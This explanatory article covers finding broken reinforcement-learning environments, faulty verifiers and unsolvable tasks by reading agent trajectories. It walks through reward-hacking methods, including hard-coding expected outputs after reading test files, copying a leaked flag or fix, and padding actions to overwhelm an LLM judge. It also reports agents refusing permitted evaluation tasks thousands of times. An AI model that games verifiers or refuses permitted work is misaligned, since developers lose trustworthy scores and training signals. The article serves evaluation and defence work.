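# Detecting Flawed Reinforcement-Learning Environments and Unachievable Tasks from Agent Trajectories

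## Environments, trajectories and the ways a score goes wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions (running commands, editing files, clicking buttons) and reading what comes back. Developers train and test agents in reinforcement-learning environments, which are software that sets a task, lets the agent act and scores the result automatically. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

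Automatic scoring lets developers run thousands of attempts without human grading, but the score can be wrong. The agent may have gamed the scoring, a bug may have spoiled the run, or the task may have been impossible from the start. Most methods for finding these faults begin with recordings of the runs.

### One task from instruction to score

In an invented coding task, a billing program has a function, `split_bill`, that takes a sum in cents and a number of people and returns a list of shares. For 100 cents and three people it returns 33, 33 and 33, which loses a cent. The agent receives this instruction: "`split_bill` loses money when the total does not divide evenly. Fix it so that the shares always add up to the total."

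The **environment** is the software world the agent works in, including its tasks, tools, starting state and verifier. Here it is a container (an isolated copy of an operating system) with the unrepaired billing code, a command line, a file editor, the instruction and the tests used to grade the result. Those tests are the **verifier**. Once the agent stops, a script runs two of them, neither of which the agent has seen. One checks that splitting 100 cents among three people gives 34, 33 and 33, which fails on the buggy code and should pass after a repair. The other checks that 90 cents still gives 30 each, as it did before the repair. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, uses the same two kinds of test, called fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. A verifier can also be a script that inspects a database, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads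 and grades the result.

The task writer usually also supplies a **reference solution**, which is taken as correct. Here it is the developers' own fix, which hands out leftover cents one at a time from the top of the list. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends having one for every task, because a known answer that passes shows that somebody can solve the task and that the graders work. Showing that an agent could solve it with only the information, tools and budget it receives is harder and needs separate evidence.

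A language model on its own only produces text. A **scaffold** turns it into an agent by adding prompts, tools and a control loop that feeds each result back to the model. A score therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and the same model can score higher or lower with a different scaffold.

In one run, the agent might list the files, open `billing.py`, call the function with 100 and 3, see the missing cent, edit the code, try again and write a closing message saying that the bug is gone. Both tests pass and the verifier records a 1. The **trajectory** is the full record: the instruction, the agent's messages and actions, the environment's replies, the final output and the score. Other writers call it a transcript, a trace or a log. (In reinforcement-learning theory, "trajectory" means only the sequence of states, actions and rewards.) The agent's closing message is weak evidence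 that the task was done. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the task succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database.

Usage of the other terms also varies. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that some use "environment" for a single container with one task and others for a whole collection.

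### The same verdict as score and as reward

An environment like this one can serve unchanged as a benchmark or as training material. People read a benchmark's pass rate, the share of runs or tasks that the verifier accepts, as a measure of ability. In training, the verdict is the reward. The training program compares several attempts at the same task and shifts the model towards those that passed. An employee of one company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps ten or twenty to one.

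A wrong verdict in a benchmark misleads whoever reads the score. In training, it teaches the model the wrong lesson each time the model repeats the behaviour. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated reward is enough for this to happen, even if the model never sees the verifier's code. *Gaia2* (2026) reports a case in which the developers of a benchmark also used its verifier as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its write actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the verifier's LLM judge until it passed answers it should have rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) documents across several experiments that such errors can cause measured reward to rise while real performance stalls or falls.

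### Four outcomes

Comparing the verdict with what the agent really achieved gives four possible outcomes. Each of these edits to `split_bill` lands in a different one:

| Outcome | The agent's edit | Shares for 100 cents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass | Hands out leftover cents one by one, from the top of the list | 34, 33, 33 | Accept |
| False pass | Adds a single cent to the top share whenever anything is left over | 34, 33, 33 | Accept |
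| True fail | Rounds every share up | 34, 34, 34 | Reject |
| False fail | Hands out leftover cents one by one, from the bottom of the list | 33, 33, 34 | Reject |

The edit in the second row is wrong. Splitting 101 cents leaves two over, but the function adds back only one, so the bill is a cent short again. The verifier accepts the edit because no test uses 101 cents. The edit in the last row does everything the instruction requires, but the verifier rejects it because the expected list has the extra cent at the other end.

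Papers on verifiers mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of right answers that it rejects. The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, 20 right and 80 wrong, and the verifier accepts all the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The false-positive rate is 10%, but 8 of the 28 accepted attempts, or 29%, are wrong. The second figure is the one that matters to someone reading a leaderboard. This share rises as the task gets harder for the agent, even if the verifier stays the same.

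Calculating either rate requires knowing which answers are right. In practice, researchers use a stricter check instead. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* states that its strict verifier is a proxy for correctness, and that a measured rate of zero means zero on the cases the experiment generated.

### Where the fault sits

A **broken task** is one whose instructions, environment or verifier prevents a capable agent from being graded fairly. The billing task can break in any of these three places.

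The *instructions* don't specify who pays the odd cent, so an agent that charges it to the last person has followed them and still fails. Anthropic describes a real fault of this type, found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests check for it at one particular path.

The *environment* is at fault if, say, the container's builder made `billing.py` read-only, so the agent finds the bug and works out the right repair but cannot save it. This case does not fit the table well. The run is a true fail, because the function still loses a cent, but it is no evidence of whether the agent can fix bugs. Environment faults can also raise scores. If the container holds the project's later history, the agent can look up the developers' own repair and copy it. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said builders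 have to guard against this.

The *verifier* is at fault because neither of its tests uses a total that leaves two cents over, so the partial fix passes. Verifiers can also be too strict. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, the grading penalised an answer of 96.12 because the expected answer was a longer value beginning 96.124991.

These locations are a convenience, and many faults involve two of them. A developer could fix the odd-cent problem by adding a sentence to the instruction or by loosening the test, and there is no fact of the matter about which of them was broken. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of τ-Bench. In these tasks an agent plays a customer-service representative who has to follow a written company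 policy, and a second language model plays the customer. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. In the remaining nine, the expected actions contradicted the policy given to the agent, so the fault involved both the verifier and the instructions.

### What counts as reward hacking

**Reward hacking** is getting a false pass by exploiting the verifier or the environment instead of doing the task. For example, if the container's builder left the test file where the agent can read it, the agent could reward hack by opening the file and adding a line to `split_bill` that returns 34, 33 and 33 whenever the input is 100 and 3. The half-repair in the table is a false pass but not reward hacking, because the agent tried to fix the function and made a mistake that the tests miss.

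*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the known cases into those where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward and those where it escapes through a bug or gap in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The distinction matters mostly for deciding whether to change what earns points or fix the environment.

The precise use of the term goes back to Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They start from two reward functions. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy is what the training program actually optimises. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and every policy earns some average amount of each reward, written *J*. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

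*J*(proxy, π) < *J*(proxy, π′) while *J*(true, π) > *J*(true, π′).

That is, an agent could switch from π to π′ and raise its proxy reward while lowering its true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worse for the owner (1 against 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because the proxy ignores the kitchen but never ranks a worse result above a better one.

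The billing task meets the definition. If an agent repairs the function properly in half its runs and fails honestly in the other half, its average verdict and true success rate are both 0.5. An agent that hard-codes the expected list every time has an average verdict of 1 and a true success rate of 0. A single reachable false pass is enough to meet the definition if honest work sometimes fails.

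Skalse and colleagues prove the stronger result that, across all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. With a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies outside these two cases always exist. They call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric, so a proxy can count as hackable for underrating strange but excellent behaviour that no training run would find. Hackability also doesn't guarantee that any agent will hack the proxy.

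For Skalse and colleagues, hackability is a relation between two reward functions, and it can hold even if no agent has exploited it. Writers on language-model agents now mostly use "reward hacking" for something an agent did in a particular run. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, applies it to any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores well. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, require that the developers or users did not intend the action and that it scores highly. They note that some people reserve the term for training while others extend it to any evaluation. The extension is a little odd, because a model under evaluation receives no reward. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts the common usage with that caveat, and treats cheating on a test as evidence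 of what the model learned in training.

That last inference is doubtful. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes "misspecified-reward exploitation", in which training reinforces behaviour the developers did not want to reward, from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task it was given. Either can occur alone. Training can reinforce flattery of the user when there is no task to cheat on, and a model can learn to cheat from training documents about reward hacking without any faulty reward. A trajectory can show task gaming at most, because it does not record the training that produced the behaviour.

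### What the verdict leaves out

An agent can get a verdict of 1 on the billing task by repairing the code properly, half-repairing it, hard-coding a list or copying the developers' answer. It can get a 0 because it made a rounding mistake, because its correct repair put the leftover cent at the wrong end, or because a file failed to save. Running the agent fifty more times gives a more exact pass rate but doesn't rule out any of these explanations. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports reading transcripts alongside pass rates partly because bugs sometimes get in an agent's way, in which case the pass rate alone would understate what it can do.

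A reader can quickly distinguish most of these cases by looking at the trajectory. If the file was read-only, an error message appears after the agent tries to save. If the agent copied the answer, the trajectory contains a command that searches the project's history. If it hard-coded the list, it reads the test file and then makes a suspiciously specific edit. For the odd cent, the reader can compare the instruction with the agent's final code and see that they agree.

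Kirgis and colleagues doubt that better benchmark design can replace reading trajectories in practice, since tasks are getting longer and agents keep finding shortcuts that no designer foresaw. They grant that a well-built benchmark would make it unnecessary in theory. Their doubt seems right, though it is a reason to read trajectories as well as build better tasks, and doing both takes effort.

This works only if the record is complete. Kirgis and colleagues want it to include the full instructions and the grader's input, rubric and decision, because without the instructions a reader cannot tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one. Even a complete record will not settle every case. The trajectory of the half-repair looks fine, because the agent reads the code, makes a sensible edit, checks it on 100 cents and gets the right answer. To find the flaw, the reader has to notice that the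 edit would fail on 101 cents, or write a test that shows it.

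## Recording agent runs and reading them for faults

Finding a fault in a run depends first on what the evaluation software saved. Kirgis and colleagues name missing context as the most common obstacle to this kind of analysis. They divide a full record into inputs, execution and outputs.

### What the record has to contain

The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts: the instruction, the tools, the conditions that end the run, and the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the task). The benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model may each supply some of these inputs, which can conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt asked the agent to abstain while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. A reader who saw only the benchmark's prompt would blame the agent for ignoring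 it.

For each step of the execution, the record needs the model's reasoning, message and action, and the environment's reply. For the outputs, it needs the final submission, the reason the run stopped, and the verifier's input, rule and decision. The verifier's details matter because grading can vary too, since an LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same answer.

In the billing task, each gap leaves a different question open:

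| Missing from the record | What a reader can no longer decide |
|---|---|
| Instruction and system prompt | Whether opening the test file broke a rule |
| Model's reasoning | Whether an edit that works only for 100 cents was a deliberate trick or a clumsy repair |
| Environment's replies | Whether the old code survived because the save failed or because the agent undid its own edit |
| Reason the run stopped | Whether the agent gave up or ran out of budget |
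| Final code | Whether the agent's closing claim is true |
| Verifier's input and decision | Whether the run failed over a lost cent, the order of the shares or a crash in the test script |

A model's intent often appears in its reasoning before it appears in its actions, though the model may not write down what drives it. Some questions don't require the whole record, and the execution alone is enough to look for signs of skill in failed runs.

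The record should also include the version of the environment. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge from Cybench, a security benchmark in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped the intended attack and read the flag from a configuration file. Cybench's own repository did not contain the exposed flag. The leak had been introduced in November 2024, when the benchmark was ported to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. The researchers had copied the January 2025 version, and the maintainers patched the leak in February. Two teams could therefore have reported scores on nominally the same challenge when only one team's version was hackable.

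### Choosing a question and a sample

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give the fullest instructions for reading runs. Most of them work at the UK institute, and NIST reports that the institute's US counterpart contributed practices from its own transcript reviews. Their steps are to define the purpose, put the runs in a database, explore them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in runs, from a keyword search to an LLM judge. Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles that largely overlap with these steps: define what the analysis should test, confirm that the record is complete enough, get labels that humans have validated, and measure how the labels relate to outcomes.

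The purpose of a scan comes first because it determines which mistakes matter. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, the scanner should above all avoid misses. False alarms do little harm in this case, because deletions are rare and a person can check each alarm quickly. Estimating how much some behaviour lowers the pass rate requires limiting both false alarms and misses, since either can bias the estimate.

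Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs when preparing the database. That made sense for their example, which concerned refusals. Someone checking for broken environments should probably keep the crashed runs, because a crash may itself be the fault they are looking for.

Then somebody has to read. Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers often rush or skip this step. Nobody can read thousands of long runs, so they suggest sampling passes and failures, short runs and long ones, and tasks on which the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A few kinds of run are especially likely to contain faults:

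- successes in suspiciously few steps, which may have used a shortcut;
- runs that ended near a message or token limit, or that hit tool errors;
- failures on easy tasks by an agent that solved much harder ones.

Some runs are worth reading in full. For others, it is enough to read the beginning and end, or the five turns before and after a suspicious moment.

After this reading, a reviewer can narrow "Why did the agent fail?" to "Did it fail because a tool was missing?" A scanner can then search for signs of a missing tool, such as the error "command not found". Dubois and colleagues advise settling questions about the environment before questions about the agent, since a faulty environment distorts any measurement of the agent's ability.

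### Counting before judging

Much of this needs no language model. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is the most detailed public example. The team ran nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025 and anonymised as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, ten times each on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks, for a total of 6,390 runs. Each run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the text a model can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. The headline results looked healthy, as newer models solved more tasks and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

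The researchers read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and then counted messages in all of them. About 30% of model B4's runs were roughly 800 messages long. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were some version of an apology and a refusal, typically sent through the tool for submitting flags. B4 called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Because B4 had not tried to solve the tasks in the 800-message runs, its pass rate did not measure its ability on those attempts.

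Other counts revealed less obvious problems. The scaffold was designed for a tool call in every message, but models B1, B2 and B3 made one in fewer than 75% of theirs. The two A models with a reasoning mode hardly used it, although the researchers had set it to high. A keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of B5's runs.

The team then used GPT-4.1 as a judge, having it read one message at a time and report whether the message contained a given statement or its equivalent, for example that the task could not be solved with the information provided. On ten tasks that no model solved, B1, B2 and B3 made statements of this sort, or asked the user for help, in 20–60% of their messages. Judging single messages proved more reliable than judging whole runs. Checking 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30, or 33p a run. At that rate, checking all 6,390 runs for one statement would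 cost about £2,100, and probably less, since the failed runs were among the longest.

UK AISI acknowledges that the study's judge covered only a subset of runs and did not see the models' reasoning, and that the researchers only spot-checked its answers. They also did not re-run B4 with the refusals fixed, so they cannot say how much its score understated its ability. Model A1 ended one attempt with a florid letter saying that it had no access to the program files it needed. Counting resignations cannot show whether such a letter is an excuse or an accurate report of a missing file.

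### Writing a rubric and checking the judge

Dubois and colleagues show how a scanner develops from a crude search into a judge with a written rubric for assigning labels. To find refusals in Cybench runs, they first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This caught a few, but models refuse in many different words. They replaced the search with an LLM judge that read the entire run and chose among four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without openly refusing) and critical refusal (the agent never attempts the task). Reading the whole run mattered because some agents refuse at first and comply later.

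Much of their advice on rubrics guards against known failings of LLM judges. Judges sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading it, so the prompt must mark where the run begins and ends. Judges also report things that are not in the run, which is less common if they have to cite the relevant lines. The judge should write its explanation before its label. A rubric for cheating should include the intended solution, because the run often does not reveal it. An "other" category lets the judge report something the researchers had not thought of.

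The next step is to check the judge's flags against human labels, mainly by measuring precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that deserve the flag, and *recall* is the share of runs deserving a flag that the judge flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. To estimate recall, the human sample must include runs that the judge did not flag, because its misses are among them. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label runs without seeing the judge's answers, and that several people label each run when the label is a matter of opinion.

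On 400 samples, their own refusal judge reached an F1 of 0.998 for refusal versus no refusal and 99% accuracy in choosing among four labels. These figures are less reliable than they look. One researcher supplied the labels, reasoning that refusal is fairly objective. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and credits the result to Sonnet 4 in the next. The researchers also refined the rubric after reviewing the validation results, then tested it on the same validation set, whereas Kirgis and colleagues advise testing the final rubric on runs not used to refine it.

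The refined rubric could hide broken tasks. It classifies a run as a refusal if the agent abandons the task and claims that the challenge is unsolvable. Some of those agents also blamed the container. If any of them were right, the scanner labels evidence of a broken task as agent misbehaviour.

The last step is to relate the labels to the verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues first compare how often each label occurs in passing and failing runs. If almost all reward hacking occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has barely inflated the score. They then compute a risk ratio. If agents pass 20 of 100 runs that contain a "command not found" error and 50 of 100 runs without one, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. This does not prove that missing commands cause failures, since tasks that require unusual tools may also be harder for other reasons. Statistical controls help, but Kirgis and colleagues would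 reserve causal claims for experiments.

### Repeated runs on the airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried out their principles on the airline part of τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark in which they found 25 faulty tasks out of 50. The usual score there is pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five of five runs. If an agent passed task *i* in *c_i* of *n_i* runs, and there are *T* tasks, then the estimate is

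pass^*k* = (1/*T*) Σ_i C(*c_i*, *k*) / C(*n_i*, *k*)

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. Each fraction is the chance that *k* runs drawn from the recorded ones all passed. With exactly five runs and *k* = 5, a task counts 1 if every run passed and 0 otherwise.

The measure rewards reliability, which suits customer service. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time passes five runs in a row only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but it will almost certainly pass at least one of five, which is the kind of score the UK institute used. The measure is also very sensitive to false fails. If a verifier wrongly rejects one correct run in ten, a perfect agent gets 59% (0.9⁵).

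Kirgis and colleagues evaluated 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on one simple scaffold. To build a rubric, they first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Greater capability should not make an agent more likely to fail, so the second pattern suggests that the answer key is wrong. Two LLM judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read failed runs along with the company policy and the answer key. A judge could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy, had reasonably done what the customer asked, and had failed because of a fault in the answer key, the data or the instructions. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand.

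Some faults were mundane. In one task the simulated customer confused the direction of a flight, and in another it cancelled a booking when it should have asked for a certificate. A cabin-upgrade tool changed only the price. Names, dates of birth and flight dates in the database did not match those elsewhere in the task. In five of the nine tasks whose answer key contradicted the policy, the key required a cancellation that the policy forbade.

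Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, mostly because it halved the number of tasks. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks amounts to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks amounts to 10. The excluded tasks had contributed only about 0.4 of a task, so agents almost never passed them five times in a row. This fits the diagnosis that those tasks were faulty, but it does not show how agents would score on them after repair. The judges also reviewed only failed runs, so they could not find false passes, which would lower the corrected figure.

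The comparison with human labels is the most useful part of the study for anyone planning to rely on an LLM judge:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Amazon AGI's manual review | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The judges missed few flawed tasks but flagged many sound ones. Of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered sound, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 9. For comparison, a judge that flagged all 50 tasks would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Either model would work well as a first filter but poorly for final decisions. The human labels may also contain errors, since the separate team at Amazon disagreed with them on 9 of the 50 tasks. The labels were not blind either, because Kirgis and colleagues made their manual check after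 the judges had produced a first set of flags. This may have increased agreement between the labels and the judges' flags.

The trajectories also showed differences between agents with similar scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

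### Changing one thing and running again

Reading a run can suggest that a missing tool caused a failure, and supplying the tool and running the agent again tests this directly. Docent, an analysis tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, supports both reading and rerunning. It uses language models to summarise runs, search them for whatever the user describes and group the results. It also saves snapshots of the agent's virtual machine, so a researcher can change a message or a tool's reply and resume the run from that point.

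Meng and colleagues applied Docent to InterCode, a set of capture-the-flag tasks at pre-collegiate level. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran five times on each of 79 tasks and solved 68.6% of the runs. Using Docent's search, the researchers found that the agent kept calling programs that the container lacked. They installed eight system packages and six Python libraries, and the solve rate rose to 78%. In its shorter announcement, Transluce credits the packages alone, but the full report also lists network access among the changes. At least one task begins with a download and needs that access, so the gain belongs to both changes. GPT-4o is long outdated and the exact numbers matter little now, but a newer agent would also lose points in a container without the right software.

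Eleven tasks remained that GPT-4o never solved. Meng and colleagues inspected them by hand and judged four to be broken:

- The stored answer to one contained a backslash error, so the verifier rejected the correct flag.
- Two required the agent to look at an image, which the scaffold did not support.
- One asked who owned an internet address, and the owner had changed since someone wrote the task.

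Nobody could have found the last fault by checking the task when it was released. Of the other seven, the agent solved five after hints, such as a suggestion to consider other number encodings, or direct edits to its code. It failed the remaining two even with such help.

The researchers also used intervention to confirm that the Cybench leak had affected the result. When they removed the flag from the tool's reply, Claude failed that challenge in ten further tries. They used the same method on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will help with harmful requests. Claude had refused to plagiarise a short story after an error message exposed a file path containing "benchmark/harmful_tools". When the researchers substituted a neutral path, Claude complied, so a bug in the environment had made the model look safer than it was.

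All of these cases began with a search result that a person then checked. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives.

### Docent and Inspect Scout in 2026

Docent has since moved towards analysis that a coding agent writes and a person audits. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) announced a public alpha in June. Transluce redesigned it because coding agents make subtle mistakes when they analyse runs, such as misreading data or picking convenient examples, and those mistakes do not show in the final answer. An analysis plan therefore splits the work into visible query steps and reading steps. Query steps filter and count runs with ordinary database commands. Reading steps send each selected run to a language model with a fixed prompt, and the model has to cite the passages behind its claims. Users can inspect the prompts and approve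 the reading steps before they run.

Transluce warns in its *Analysis Plans* documentation that a language model asked to compare two runs is likely to report a difference whether or not a valid one exists. It suggests having the model measure something in each run separately, such as how long the agent explored files before editing, and then comparing the numbers oneself. Users can also upload human labels to measure how well a judge performs.

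The UK institute and Meridian Labs built the main open-source alternative, Inspect Scout, which supplied the worked examples for Dubois and colleagues. According to the *Inspect Scout* documentation, the tool reads runs from Inspect and several other logging systems, including Claude Code's. It offers text search and LLM scanners, and compares their results with human-labelled runs. The standard example of an LLM scanner is a yes-or-no question about whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from completing its task.

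Scanners can now run during an evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Scanners* documentation, Inspect stores their findings separately from the scores, so a mistaken flag doesn't change the results. Inspect also lets a benchmark use a scanner as a scorer, for example to add a reward-hacking check to the reported metrics. Anyone who does this needs to know the scanner's error rates first, because its mistakes will affect those metrics.

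## Telling an agent's failure from a broken task

When an agent keeps failing a task, the task may be too hard for it or may be broken, and the pass rate is zero in either case. The easiest first step in telling them apart is to count the failures, because agents should eventually pass a sound task that they can sometimes solve.

### What repeated failure shows

Let *b* be the share of tasks that no run can pass because they are broken, and let *p* be the chance that one run passes a sound task. A broken task always gives zero passes in *n* runs, and a sound one does so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Bayes' rule then gives

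P(broken | 0 passes in *n* runs) = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)^*n*)

Suppose a benchmark has 100 broken tasks and 900 sound ones, and an agent has a 5% chance of solving any given sound task on each run. After 20 runs of each task, about 323 sound tasks are still unsolved (900 × 0.95²⁰), so an unsolved task has a 24% chance of being broken (100/423). After 64 runs, only about 34 sound tasks are still unsolved, and the chance rises to 75%.

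Repeated failure is therefore a reasonable way to choose which tasks to inspect, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that models often failed. But the result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows for a task that nobody has solved:

| Assumption about the sound tasks (10% of all tasks are broken) | Broken, given 0 of 20 | Broken, given 0 of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents solve each one 20% of the time | 91% | over 99% |
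| Agents solve each one 5% of the time | 24% | 75% |
| Agents solve each one 1% of the time | 12% | 17% |
| Agents solve nine in ten of them 5% of the time and can never solve the rest | 21% | 45% |

The last row describes a weakness that all the agents share. More runs cannot raise that row's probability above 53%, because a task too hard for every available agent looks exactly like a broken one.

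*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from educational testing in which an agent's chance of success is σ(θ − β), where θ is the agent's ability, β is the task's difficulty and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If β exceeds θ by 3, the agent passes 4.7% of its runs. If β exceeds θ by 5, it passes 0.7%, and there is a 65% chance that 64 runs all fail. Running the same agent again doesn't change the gap between θ and β. Trying other models changes θ, but shared weaknesses are common, so the models may all have the same one.

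Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 54 benchmarks and found that a single shared capability factor explained most of the variation in scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard's data, against 13% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, which is awkward because the strongest models are the natural choice for testing whether a task is solvable. That study used questions rather than agent tasks, so its exact figures may not carry over.

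### Behind 125 unsolved tasks

The calculation treats every failed run alike, but the recordings often show why a run failed. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined records left by the builders of Terminal-Bench 3, covering 639 tasks and 28,801 runs. Besides ordinary attempts, the records include runs of the reference solution, runs that submitted nothing and runs whose prompt told the agent to pass by any available route.

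No ordinary attempt passed on 125 of the tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues sorted these by the first of the following descriptions that applied:

- The reference solution failed (14 tasks).
- Infrastructure faults caused at least half of the ordinary failures (8 tasks).
- An agent had passed only by defeating the verifier, and a saved file proved it (4 tasks).
- The reference solution had run at least once and had always passed (78 tasks, which they call "certified-unsolved candidates").
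- The evidence did not settle the matter (21 tasks).

Agents failed `iron-codex` 33 times and `pipeline-tied-weights` 18 times. With the 10% and 5% assumptions, the formula gives a 38% chance that `iron-codex` is broken and a 22% chance that `pipeline-tied-weights` is. But the count leaves out how the runs failed, and the recordings suggest that `pipeline-tied-weights` is more likely to be broken. All 18 of its runs ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantial work. On `iron-codex`, the reference solution passes, and the median failed run produced about 275,000 tokens of output.

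If the first three groups count as faulty, 21% of the unsolved tasks are faulty, and adding every unsettled case raises the share to 38%. Shi and colleagues found a similar share while building Harbor-Index, a collection of hard tasks taken from many benchmarks. They began with tasks that three leading models passed in at most a third of 18 runs, and human reviewers rejected roughly one third of the hardest candidates as broken.

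The label "certified" overstates the evidence for the 78 candidates. For 53 of them, the evidence is a single run of the reference solution. Agents may also have failed the candidate tasks for reasons unrelated to the intended difficulty. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for task writers, recommends comparing the step where runs fail with the step the writer expected to be hard. If a task is meant to test cryptography but every run fails while installing a package, a score of zero is not evidence about cryptographic ability. Running the reference solution and comparing failure points are both different from proving that nobody could complete a task, which takes another kind of proof.

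Searching only for tasks with a zero pass rate also misses tasks that are faulty but not impossible. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied 555 proposed tasks that the benchmark's maintainers had rejected. They used an LLM judge to identify the main reason for each rejection from the review discussion. The average pass rate was 17% for tasks rejected as ambiguous and 18% for those rejected as broken or unpredictable. These averages may combine tasks that no agent passed with tasks that agents passed often, and the search would miss the second kind.

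### Four labels for a failed run

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, use four labels for a run that the verifier rejected. Applied to the billing task, they work as follows:

| Label | Criterion | Billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agent failure | The run does not satisfy the task, and a human grader would also reject it | The agent rounds every share up |
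| Verifier error | The result satisfies the task, but the verifier rejects it | The agent gives the odd cent to the last person |
| Broken task | The instructions ask for something infeasible, the expected answer is out of date, or the environment or scaffold blocks completion | The agent cannot save its repair because the file is read-only |
| Unclear | The evidence cannot establish which label is right | The final code is missing from the record |

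"Broken task" here excludes faulty verifiers, which the term covers in general use. The distinction is useful because the two faults need different repairs. After a verifier error, someone can correct the verifier and rescore the old run, but if the environment stopped the agent, that run contains no finished work to score.

The reader first compares the result with the instruction, ignoring the verdict. Shi and colleagues describe a task from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro whose tests check for specific identifiers and log-message formats that the instruction doesn't mention. An agent that builds the requested feature with other names has done the task, so its failure is a verifier error. If the verifier is a language model, the reader can also submit the same result again to see whether the verdict changes. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark graded by one shared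 model judge, the verdict changed on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks. For 47 tasks, the judge rejected a correct paraphrase.

If the result falls short, the next step is to look for something that would have stopped any agent. Shi and colleagues found such an obstacle in the version of Gaia2 they had converted to run in their framework. The verifier waited for simulated events that the converted environment never sent, and the four tasks that reached human review timed out whatever the agent did.

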